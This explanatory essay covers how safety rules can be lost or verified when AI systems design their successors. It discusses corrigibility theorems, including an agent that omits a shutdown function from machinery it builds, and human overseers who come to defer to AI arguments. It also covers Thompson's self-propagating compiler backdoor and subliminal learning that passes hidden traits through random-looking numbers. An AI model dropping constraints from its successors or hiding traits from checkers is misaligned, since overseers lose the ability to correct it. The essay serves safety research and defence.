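# Verifying that safety rules survive when machines design and build their successors

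## What has to be verified when one machine builds another?

Machines now help design, train and manufacture other machines, some of which go on to do design work themselves. A safety rule that engineers have confirmed in one machine may not hold in the next, so someone has to check it again, often with software that the earlier machine wrote. Verifying successor systems means finding good grounds for confidence that the rule holds in every machine in the line, including those that nobody has built yet.

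### Origins and present practice

The mathematician John von Neumann lectured on machines that build machines at the University of Illinois in December 1949, and Arthur Burks edited the lectures for publication after his death. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last, yet living things have grown more elaborate over time. He proposed that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts, probably in the millions, can make only simpler machines, while a machine above that threshold can make others as complex as itself or more so. The mathematician I. J. Good applied the idea to intelligence. In a 1959 passage reprinted by Muehlhauser (2012), he expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine,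 and thought it important to give such machines the aim of serving people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed teaching a machine its own construction and then asking it for a larger and more economical design. The best-known version of the idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). Its central passage, which Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes and dates to 1965, calls that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition covers only the first machine, and most of the difficulty lies in whether the better machines it designs would be docile too.

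AI models already do part of the work of building their successors. In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have for years used one generation of AI models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthropic says its model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's Grok models builds the next, though not yet without people. This process, in which AI systems improve the means of making later AI systems, is usually called recursive self-improvement, but companies disagree about how much human involvement the term allows. Ordinary users can now see it on a small scale. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026)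 describes asking a commercial AI system, in one general prompt, to train as large a language model as it could. The system did so without further help, then improved the result on request. The new model was far weaker than the system that trained it.

### Terms, and a cart in a warehouse

A *builder* is a system that designs, trains or manufactures another system, called its *successor*. One step from builder to successor is a *generation*. When successors become builders in turn, the generations form a *chain*. A *constraint* is a rule that a system must not break, whatever else it is trying to achieve. *Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a constraint holds. The *checker* is the person, program or model that decides whether to adopt a successor.

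In a hypothetical warehouse, carts carry goods along aisles that people also use. An automated design system, D1, writes a cart's controller, C1, the program that reads the sensors and drives the motors. The constraint is that the cart must not move while a person is within one metre. C1 works. Later D1 writes its own replacement, D2, which will write the controller C2 for the next model of cart and, in time, another design system, D3.

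So D1 has two successors of different kinds. C1 builds nothing, and its branch of the chain ends there. Any flaw in D2, which is a builder, can reach every later cart.

The one-metre rule doesn't specify which part of the cart to measure from, or what should happen when a person steps up to a cart that is already rolling and can't stop instantly. The engineers who tested C1 had to settle both points. If D2 receives the rule without those decisions, it receives a vaguer rule than the one they tested C1 against.

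### Three claims behind one approval

A checker that adopts D2 is relying on three claims:

- This successor keeps the constraint.
- It will build only successors that keep the constraint and that will do the same with whatever they build.
- The checker is still fit to judge.

When the successor is C1, engineers can test the claim about its own conduct in the familiar way, by putting a dummy in the aisle at various distances and seeing whether the cart moves. The same claim means little for D2, a design program with no motors, which keeps the one-metre rule only because it cannot move a cart towards anybody. D2's safety depends on the controllers and design systems it will write.

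The *inheritance requirement* covers this. It is the demand that a system keep the constraint and also build only successors that keep it and meet this same demand. The definition refers to itself, so it helps to unroll it:

- H₀(x): x keeps the constraint.
- Hₙ₊₁(x): x keeps the constraint, and every system that x builds satisfies Hₙ.
- The inheritance requirement: x satisfies Hₙ for every n.

The self-reference is necessary. Suppose the checker required only H₁ of D2, meaning that D2 must keep the rule and build only systems that keep it. D2 could then build D3, which also has no motors and so keeps the rule trivially. D2 would satisfy H₁ even if D3 then wrote a controller that drives into people.

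An early formal statement comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, for instance by switching it off. Their definition allows a corrigible system to create new agents only if those agents are also corrigible. Because this clause is part of the definition, it binds every later generation. They also list five mathematical conditions for an agent with a shutdown button. The matching condition there is narrower, requiring the agent's goals to favour building successors only insofar as those successors obey shutdown commands. Read literally, this covers only the first generation of successors. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper of January 2026, makes the formal condition recursive. Every sub-agent that the agent creates must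 satisfy the same shutdown conditions at all future steps, including the condition on its own sub-agents. Both works are about shutdown and closely related behaviour. The inheritance requirement applies the same form to any constraint, including a rule about carts.

### Why a good test of the successor is not enough

Two candidate design systems could write exactly the same controller for the current cart. One contains a general routine that puts the one-metre rule into every controller. The other learned the rule from an example for this cart and will leave it out for any cart with a different sensor. A checker may drive the cart at dummies ten thousand times without a failure, but no test of the controller can tell the design systems apart, because their controllers are identical.

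A proof of good conduct does not close the gap either, and Soares and colleagues have a theorem to that effect. Their agent has an ordinary score N, for the work it is supposed to do, and a shutdown score S, which takes over if someone presses the button. An agent built this way might try to prevent the press, or to cause it, whenever one of the two situations promised a higher score. To remove that incentive they add a correction f to the shutdown score, which depends on the agent's first action a:

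f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Here E stands for the expected value. Once someone presses the button, f is already fixed, so the agent provably maximises S and shuts down. Earlier, when the agent is still choosing a, its expected score if nobody presses is E[N | no press, a]. If somebody does press, its expected score is S plus the correction. The S terms cancel, which leaves E[N | no press, a] again, so the shutdown score does not affect the agent's choice of a.

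Soares and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. The numbers here are invented. Software that halts the machines when someone presses the button takes slightly longer to write, so the ordinary score is 99, and the shutdown score is 0. Software without the halt function gives an ordinary score of 100 and a shutdown score of −1,000, because the machines keep running. If the button is pressed, the agent's total is 0 + (99 − 0) = 99 with the halt function and −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 without it. The penalty cancels out, so the agent would leave out the halt function even if the penalty were a million. It always obeys the button itself, but it won't give up even a small amount of ordinary score to make its machinery obey.

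This result covers one way of combining two goals in a model with three time steps, and the proof does not address how present-day trained models behave. Soares and colleagues mention that Stuart Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids this particular failure but has others. The counterexample is still enough to show that a machine's obedience does not guarantee that what it builds will obey.

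It also raises the question of how much time and effort a builder should spend on passing a constraint on. There has to be some limit, since a builder could otherwise spend all its resources checking and rechecking its own safety. If D2 kept verifying the one-metre rule indefinitely, for example, it would never deliver a controller. Soares and colleagues left the question open in 2015.

Nayebi gives the agent five separately scored goals, weighted so that deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact all outrank the task. The resulting guarantee extends to agents that create sub-agents, but only because creating a sub-agent is defined as copying the parent's values. We cannot assume this copying happens when a design system writes its replacement from scratch. Nayebi also considers agents whose values an attacker has overwritten, and proves that no algorithm can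 decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the safety conditions. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The proof rules out a method that works on all agents, but it leaves room for a proof about one particular design system that was written to make such a proof possible.

The claim about the checker is the easiest to forget, because a bad checker produces the same record of passes as a safe successor. A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe controller would probably have failed. Say the warehouse's checker is a simulator in which all the people stand upright. C1 stops for any obstacle, so the lack of other postures does no harm. C2 recognises people by their legs, so it may fail to recognise a worker who is kneeling to pick up a box. The same unchanged simulator was adequate for C1 but is not adequate for C2, and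 running C2 through it again will not reveal this. Engineers would have to examine the simulator separately, for instance by giving it controllers with deliberate faults and counting how many it catches.

Human checkers can also become unable to do their job. Conitzer describes a development process in which AI does all the work and people approve the proposed steps, and warns that the people may eventually have trouble following the process and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to resist a superhuman system's arguments about its successor. This is an analogy without measurements, but it describes a real way for human approval to become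 a formality.

### Copying, redesign and retraining

How a constraint gets lost depends on how the builder makes its successor.

In exact copying, the successor is the same program. This is much the easiest case to verify, because comparing the two files shows whether the copy is faithful. Two dangers remain. First, the surroundings may differ. For example, C1 may no longer keep people safe when copied perfectly onto a heavier cart with longer braking distances. Second, a copying error may go unnoticed. Von Neumann noticed that a random change to the parts a machine needs to reproduce will usually end its lineage, whereas a change to the description of an additional part passes to later generations. The one-metre rule is such an additional part. A design system can write a working replacement without it, so reproduction does not remove the fault.

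In a redesign, by contrast, the builder writes something new to meet a specification, so a constraint that nobody wrote down tends to disappear. For example, C1 may have a crude sensor that cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so it stops two metres short of everything. Because the cart never comes close to breaking the one-metre rule, nobody lists that rule as a separate requirement. When the warehouse asks for faster deliveries, D2 fits a better sensor and removes stops that seem needless, including some that kept people safe. But engineers can usually read a design like this, compare it with a written constraint, and sometimes prove that it complies.

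When the builder retrains a model instead, it adjusts numerical parameters until the model's behaviour scores better on some measure, and no single line in the result contains the rule about one metre. If the new training data include few scenes with people close to a cart, or if the measure counts deliveries, behaviour in those scenes can change while the average score improves. The checker therefore has to test a sample of encounters, which can miss rare failures. A controller that fails in one encounter out of a hundred will still pass all of 300 independent trials about 5 per cent of the time.

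Real generations mix all of these. D2 might keep D1's route planner unchanged, rewrite the code generator and retrain the model that recognises people in camera images. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, and so does the combination. Even an exact copy of D1's braking routine will not stop the cart for a kneeling person if the retrained detector that feeds it no longer detects people who kneel.

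## How does uncertainty grow over many generations?

Suppose the engineers have examined D2 part by part and are 99 per cent sure that it has the same one-metre rule as D1. That may be good enough for one approval, but D2 will write D3, D3 will write D4, and the rule could be lost at each replacement.

### One line of design systems

Call it a *lapse* when a generation goes wrong in a way that would drop the rule, and let p be the chance of a lapse in any one generation. If lapses are independent of one another, and nobody ever restores a lost rule, the rule survives n generations with probability

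S(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of the rule lapsing at each generation is p = 0.01, the rule has a 90 per cent chance of surviving 10 generations, 61 per cent for 50 and 37 per cent for 100. The chance falls below half at generation 69. For a 95 per cent chance of keeping the rule over 50 generations, (1 − p)⁵⁰ must equal 0.95, so p must be about 0.1 per cent. The 1 per cent lapse rate that looked good enough for D2 is about ten times too high for a chain of that length.

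Independence is a strong thing to assume about machines that write one another. The *union bound* does without it. However the lapses are connected, the chance of at least one is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

P(at least one lapse in n generations) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The sum of the per-generation risks counts a history with two lapses twice, so it can overstate the total risk but never understate it. For 50 generations at 0.1 per cent each, the bound is 5 per cent, close to the 4.9 per cent expected if lapses were independent. For 100 generations at 1 per cent each, the bound is 100 per cent, which is uninformative. Since only the total matters, engineers can fix it in advance and divide it among the separate approvals as an error budget.

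How far the true risk lies below the bound depends on why lapses happen. If they all stem from one misunderstanding in the original specification that affects either every generation or none, a line of 100 generations has only a 1 per cent chance of losing the rule, compared with 63 per cent if lapses are independent.

Nobody knows p in advance, of course, and the chain's own record is a poor guide to it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far to trust the next product of a development method that has always succeeded before. A design system that writes its replacement is such a method. Suppose that it has succeeded n times out of n, each time independently and with the same unknown probability, and that the observer began in complete ignorance of that probability. The expected chance of success next time is then

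(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten good generations, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is 11/12, or 92 per cent. On the same assumptions, the chance that the next ten all succeed is 11/21, or about 52 per cent. The 50-generation chain needs an expected success rate of 99.9 per cent, which requires a record of 998 good generations. A chain can't produce that record in time to use it. Littlewood and Strigini think even these figures are probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters, and there is no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

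### Three successors each

If every design system writes three others, perhaps for three different warehouses, the fifth generation has 3⁵ = 243 systems, each five steps from the original. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of losing the rule, a fifth-generation system lacks it with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent, so on average about 12 of the 243 will lack it. There are 363 steps across all five generations, and the chance that the rule survives all of them is under 3 per cent.

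The 12 is an average of very uneven outcomes. A lapse in the first generation affects 81 fifth-generation systems, while a lapse in the fifth affects only one. Early lapses are rarer by the same proportion, so each generation contributes about 2.4 of the 12. But the first generation has only three systems to examine, so an hour of checking there protects far more machines than an hour on the fifth.

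The shared misunderstanding looked almost harmless in a single line of successors, but here it is worse than its average effect suggests. It does no harm 99% of the time, and in the other 1% it removes the rule from all 243 systems at once, leaving no sound branch to go back to.

### When errors settle and when they grow

The survival formula treats the rule as present or absent, and its loss as permanent. Many faults come in degrees, though, and people repair some of them. Let e(t) be the size of the error in generation t, and suppose that

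e(t+1) = c·e(t) + d

Here each redesign multiplies the inherited error by c and adds a new error d. If c is below 1, old errors fade and the total approaches d/(1 − c). If c is 1, the total rises by d with each redesign. If c is above 1, the total grows exponentially.

In the warehouse, e could be the number of centimetres by which a cart stops too close to a person. Suppose D1 has no error and each redesign adds 2 cm.

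| c | Error after 10 generations | Long-run error | Generation at which the cart can touch a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 cm | 4 cm | never |
| 0.9 | 13 cm | 20 cm | never |
| 0.99 | 19 cm | 200 cm | 69 |
| 1 | 20 cm | no limit | 50 |
| 1.1 | 32 cm | no limit | 19 |

An error can level off and still be too large to be safe. At c = 0.99 the error does eventually level off, but the cart hits someone before then. It is also hard to tell early on which row applies, because after ten generations the errors for c = 0.99 and c = 1 differ by only a centimetre.

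The error has to be measured from the original rule, because comparing each generation with its predecessor would show only a few centimetres of change. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for recursive self-improvement, also measures drift from the initial model, because short-term swings between cycles could otherwise hide a long-term trend.

The same equation covers rules that people restore after losing them. If each generation restores a missing rule with probability r, the chance that the rule is missing follows the equation with c = 1 − p − r and d = p, and it settles at p/(p + r). With a 1 per cent lapse rate and a 20 per cent chance of repair, this limit is just under 5 per cent, however long the chain. With no repair, the equation reduces to the survival formula, and the chance that the rule is missing rises towards 100 per cent.

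Repair does not always lower c. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that some large systems have reached the point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. But *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet of aircraft significantly safer in the long run, even when the repairs are imperfect. Both can be true of the same system at different ages. The aircraft model also relies on an industry that reports and investigates every incident, and a chain of design systems may have no such process.

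### Would roughly obedient machines correct themselves?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has given a reason to expect c below 1 when the builder is corrigible. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his starting point, that an agent generally prefers to build agents that share its own preferences. If it has inherited a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion will persist, and may get worse if later agents also pass on their values badly. A corrigible agent, in Christiano's sense, prefers to build agents that share the *overseer's* preferences. It can do this while knowing those preferences only roughly, because it knows that the overseer would want a rough version improved. Christiano compares such a line of systems to people walking along the floor of a ravine, where the slope corrects small missteps, rather than along a balance beam, where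 any misstep could make them fall.

On this account, if D2 has a slightly wrong idea of which part of the cart to measure from, it would ask the engineers, and D3 would get it right. This assumes that the first system is already close enough to corrigible, that D2 or the engineers notice the error and know how to fix it, and that no redesign is so drastic that the successor lands outside the ravine.

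*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes the assumption that somebody will notice the faults. Its example is a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but must promise a customer that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake trials expose leaks and drag, and the builder fixes them until every trial goes well. The remaining faults are those that only a storm would expose, so more lake trials will not help. The builder needs a theory of how storms differ from lakes. The essay claims that AI developers have no such theory for the difference between a model under test and the same model after it has helped to redesign itself. Training a model against examples of bad behaviour may remove the cause, or may only teach the model to pass the test. A corrigible AI is also mostly guessing about future conditions.

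In the equation, the two errors have different values of c. The visible error shrinks while the hidden one stays the same or grows, until nearly all the remaining error is hidden. The essay accepts that every fault caught improves the odds, but it also forecasts that this route to advanced AI is almost certain to fail. That forecast is much more subjective, because it comes from imagining designs that would pass every test and then go wrong, which the essay concedes can overestimate the risk.

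Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, put the worry into a theorem. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and values the future less the further off it is, multiplying by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. The most it can ever expect is therefore 1/(1 − γ). At each step it acts, and also chooses the policy that it will follow at the next step, so it can rewrite itself completely at any time. Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that this freedom does no harm to a perfectly rational agent. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose plan, judged at the outset, falls short of the best possible by at most a small amount ε. After t steps, the value it can expect to have lost may be nearly as large as

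min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

At step 1, the agent discounts a loss of δ at step t to γᵗ⁻¹δ. It tolerates any loss whose discounted value is less than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the most the agent could earn. With γ = 0.9, that maximum is 10. If ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 0.3 at step 11, and the whole 10 by step 45. A more patient agent with γ = 0.99 could lose everything only after about 690 steps.

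At the start, the agent agrees to a self-modification whose terrible consequences are so far ahead that they barely affect its decision. This differs from a small fault that gets copied and enlarged. By definition, a version that is still within ε of the best choice in its own situation has lost no more than ε. A checker who judged every version afresh by the original standard, and enforced that limit, would stop the loss from growing.

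Tětek and colleagues also find that three imperfections do not get worse with time if the agent optimises perfectly: a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs and the wrong discount rate. For instance, if the agent's score for each step is off by at most ε, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. This partly supports Christiano, because a roughly correct goal does not have to decay. But the goal doesn't improve either, because the model includes nobody who could correct it.

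That is the main difference between the two arguments. Tětek and colleagues look for the worst case, assuming unlimited self-modification, no reward or penalty for modifying oneself, exponential discounting and no human correction. They say that not every such agent would do this badly, and that their result is a reason for more research on corrigibility. Christiano assumes that correction is available and that the builder wants it. Neither argument gives a measured value of c for any real system. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Everitt and colleagues with conditional results for idealised agents, and cites Tětek and colleagues separately for their study of bounded rationality. It treats as an open question how well such guarantees last when language models revise the process that improves them, and notes that anyone who relies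 on a guarantee must check it again after such a revision.

### What failure-free tests can show

Engineers can replace assumed numbers with measured ones by testing. A controller that fails in a fraction f of encounters will pass N independent trials with probability (1 − f)ᴺ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the same expression for a program that handles a series of inputs without failing. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After N trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. To show at that confidence level that C2 fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

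The engineers need another 30,000 trials for the next redesign, since the old trials tested a different controller. Over 50 generations, that comes to 1.5 million trials, which test only the controllers and not the systems that design them. Suppose the engineers want the same confidence that D2 leaves the rule out of fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the controllers it writes. They would have to get D2 to write 3,000 controllers for a fair sample of jobs and find the rule in every one. At 30,000 trials per controller, that is 90 million trials for a single design system.

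The trials also have to resemble real use statistically, because even a million encounters with upright dummies provide little evidence about safety around kneeling workers. Bloomfield and Rushby say this resemblance requires an accurate picture of how often each situation arises, a random sample drawn from that distribution, equipment that reproduces the real surroundings, and a reliable way to decide whether each trial succeeded.

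For the most demanding applications, testing would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs along the way does not help much. In one experiment that they reanalyse, removing successive bugs reduced a program's failure rate per input from 98 per cent to under 0.08 per cent. If that trend continued, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough for the flight computer, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

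Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by another route. Somebody who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. A stronger claim requires more knowledge. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if examining the design has made engineers 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, n hours without failure justify expecting about another 10n. Operators can also begin with a small fleet and extend the claim as experience accumulates. Both methods assume that the future will be like the past. Bloomfield and Rushby list software updates among the things that can undermine this assumption, and replacing D1 with D2 changes the whole system.

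Faster computers have made some long tests practical. A simulator can put a cart through 30,000 encounters quickly, and Butler and Finelli had allowed that testing can work for systems that receive few inputs and run much faster in the laboratory than in service. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that simulation has made very long tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator and the program that judges the results can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea, often attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to every system, since what engineers can establish depends on the system and on the evidence they can gather about it.

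Littlewood and Strigini consider a series of products, each only a minor improvement on the last and each kept in service long enough to build up a convincing record. In principle, such a series could start from ordinary reliability and reach a very high level. The approach works best when the parts interact in simple ways, because strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another that was never designed to bear it. It is also slow, because each generation must build up its record before the next one replaces it.

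### When builder and checker share a mistake

Suppose D2's builder drops the rule in 2 per cent of generations, and the checker misses 5 per cent of the faults that engineers plant to test it. If the errors are independent, the probability that the builder drops the rule and the checker misses it in a given generation is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent, which is exactly the rate required for the 50-generation chain.

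Now suppose that half of the builder's lapses come from a training set in which everyone is standing, and that the checker learned from the same images, so it misses all of these lapses. The chance of an undetected lapse in each generation becomes 1.05 per cent, with 1 per cent from the shared half and 0.05 per cent from the rest. The chance of keeping the rule for 50 generations falls from 95 per cent to 59 per cent. Testing with planted faults did not reveal this, because the engineers who planted them did not think of kneeling workers either.

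Software engineers have direct evidence that separately written programs fail together. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99 per cent level.

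Programs can fail together because their programmers make the same mistake, but Littlewood and Strigini note that this can also happen when their makers had nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Say that 1 encounter in 100 is hard, and that the builder's controller and the checker's reference program each get half of the hard ones wrong and all the others right. Each errs in 0.5 per cent of encounters. Multiplying these rates, as if the errors were independent, predicts a joint error once in 40,000 encounters, but the true figure is once in 400. A second program still helps, since either one alone would let an error through once in 200 encounters, but it helps much less than the multiplication suggests.

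Testing also cannot establish that two programs fail independently enough for very high reliability. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together only about once in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually came once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92 per cent chance of showing none. The testers might well conclude that the versions were independent, and so overrate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

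The overlap between builder and checker can also change from one generation to the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how an evaluator's blind spots may grow worse with each round if developers revise it using outputs that it selected earlier. A checker that once approved a detector that misses kneeling workers would then learn what a good detector looks like from that detector's successes. The probability of a wrong approval would rise with every generation, and a calculation based on the checker's original 5 per cent would not account for the increase.

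## Can a hidden fault pass from builder to successor?

An engineer who looked through the training images could have noticed that nobody in them was kneeling. With other faults, a checker could read the design or the data line by line and still approve a faulty successor. A compiler can pass a fault to the next compiler even though the new one's source code is clean, and a language model can pass a preference to another model through lists of numbers that look random.

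### Thompson's compiler

A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people write and read, into an executable, which a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version builds the next.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives a harmless example of information passing from one compiler to the next without appearing in the source code. Programmers in C type \n for a new line, and Thompson describes adding \v for a vertical tab. The natural way to do this is to define \v as \v in the compiler's source, but the existing compiler rejects that because it has no definition of \v yet. So the programmer first writes the character's number, 11, then compiles the source and installs the result. The source can then define \v as \v. The number 11 no longer appears in it, and every later compiler gets the number from the executable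 that compiled it.

Thompson used the same route for a back door. He altered the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted that, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled the altered source once, installed the executable and restored the original source. From then on, compiling the clean source produced a corrupted compiler, which produced a corrupted login program.

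The fault is recursive, like the inheritance requirement. The compiler adds the back door and builds only compilers that do both. In the warehouse, such a compiler could leave the one-metre rule out of every cart's controller, even if D2 had written the rule correctly and the engineers had read it. Driving carts at dummies would soon expose a rule that was always missing, but an attacker could make the omission depend on a rare condition, such as a particular date.

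Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people from code they did not write entirely themselves, and that the same trick in a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to detect. He had found the idea in an Air Force security review whose details he could not trace. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) credits the idea to Karger and Schell in 1974. Wheeler also records a real attack on compilers in 2009, when the Win32.Induc virus altered installed copies of a compiler for the language Delphi, which then infected every program they compiled.

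### Compiling the source twice

Recompiling the clean source with the suspect compiler is no test, because a corrupted compiler reproduces itself. Wheeler's method, *diverse double-compiling*, brings in a second compiler from elsewhere. Let A be the suspect compiler's executable, s its source code, and T an unrelated compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, where A's makers built it by compiling s with a compiler that also came from s, the steps are:

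1. Compile s with A, and check that the result is identical to A. This confirms that the engineers have the right source, tools and settings.
2. Compile s with T. Call the result B₁.
3. Compile s again, this time with B₁. Call the result B₂.
4. Compare B₂ with A, bit by bit.

Nobody expects B₁ to look like A, since T and A translate the same source into different instructions. But if both translations are honest, B₁ and A behave in the same way, because s determines what they do. Given the same input, they must give the same output. Writing c(s, X) for the result of compiling s with X, the test is whether

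c(s, c(s, T)) = A

In Thompson's case, B₂ does not match A. T has no code that recognises the C compiler's source, so B₁ is clean. B₁ then builds a clean B₂, which lacks A's two hidden alterations.

If an earlier compiler with different source code built A, step 2 uses that compiler's source and step 3 uses A's own. The same procedure can handle two compilers that build each other, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java.

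Using an automated theorem prover, Wheeler proved that, given certain assumptions, a match means A does what its source code says. Somebody still has to read the source to check that it is safe, but that is far easier than reading an executable. A second proof shows that an uncorrupted compiler will match if its output depends only on its input and T interprets the source as the source requires. A mismatch therefore means that at least one assumption was false, perhaps for an innocent reason.

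T can be slow, and it can even contain back doors, as long as they do not affect this particular job. A small, simple compiler may be the best choice, since engineers have a better chance of proving it correct. If they dropped A and used T for everything, they would have to trust T alone. When they use T only to check A, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways.

Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs, seems to undermine this. Wheeler replies that those programs had to be right on a million inputs, whereas here only the source files for one compiler and its parent matter. The hidden fault is also an elaborate piece of self-copying code, which two teams are very unlikely to write by accident. Two compilers might still share an ordinary bug that garbles s in the same way, and the comparison would then miss it. Wheeler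 expects this to be rare in mature compilers, which seems reasonable for those that routinely compile themselves as a test.

### Getting the same bits again

Diverse double-compiling works in practice, although it takes a lot of routine effort. Wheeler tested it on two small Lisp compilers written by Goerigk, one clean and one deliberately corrupted, each of which could reproduce itself from the clean source code. The method's output matched the clean compiler but not the corrupted one, and the lines that differed included code that looked for a login program.

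Wheeler then tested GCC, a large compiler in wide commercial use, with Intel's C compiler as T. The results differed at first because GCC's build procedure had written the name of the working directory into the executable and, contrary to its documentation, had reused a library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it. Once he had dealt with both problems, the files matched exactly. The results for tcc, a smaller C compiler, differed because it stored ten-byte numbers in twelve-byte spaces and never set the last two bytes. An attempt to recreate the copy of GCC supplied with Fedora Linux had failed because the Fedora project had not kept enough information about how it was made.

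None of these differences was malicious, but any of them would have made a malicious one harder to spot. *Reproducible builds* remove them by controlling every input, so that anyone with the same source, tools and settings gets the same bits. They do not expose Thompson's fault on their own, because his corrupted compiler is also reproducible. In *bootstrappable builds*, engineers start with a program small enough to check by hand and build each larger compiler from the one before, so that no step relies on an executable of unknown origin. Showing that the hardware is sound still requires separate evidence.

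### Owls in the numbers

A trained model has no equivalent of a compiler's source code, which specifies what the compiler should do. Much of its behaviour comes from training examples, which other models increasingly generate. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, and in *Nature* in 2026, that examples generated by a model can carry traits that nobody can see in them. They called this *subliminal learning*.

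van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat part of it. A model called the teacher receives a standing instruction to love owls, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything else. The experimenters then fine-tune a student, meaning that they train an existing model a little further, on the remaining numbers. The student starts as a copy of the model that the teacher was made from, and never sees the instruction about owls. Asked for its favourite animal, it names the owl more often than before. A control student trains on numbers from the same model without the instruction, which rules out the possibility that number lists in general make models fond of owls. Cloud and colleagues found the effect with computer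 code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers, and with a tendency towards misaligned behaviour as well as with animals.

In the repeat, the effects on a Qwen model with seven billion parameters varied widely. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, the model named him in about 78 per cent of answers about politicians, against 0.06 per cent for the control. Other effects were small or reversed, with students of the elephant, dog and tiger teachers naming those animals less often than the control did. Google's Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. A simple statistical classifier could barely tell the teachers' numbers from the control numbers, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.5.

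Removing a few suspicious items is unlikely to help. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students imitated only a randomly chosen part of the teacher's internal state. The preference faded gradually as that part shrank, as expected if the signal is spread thinly throughout. Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters then answered unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with the teacher's 95.2.

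### Why a shared starting point matters

A short calculation shows why it helps if teacher and student begin with the same parameters. Suppose that learning to prefer owls shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On any set of examples, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter. The student now takes a small training step u that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's. With squared error as the measure of closeness and a small positive step size η,

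u = ηJᵀJΔ

The part of this step that lies along the teacher's own shift is proportional to

Δ · u = η|JΔ|²

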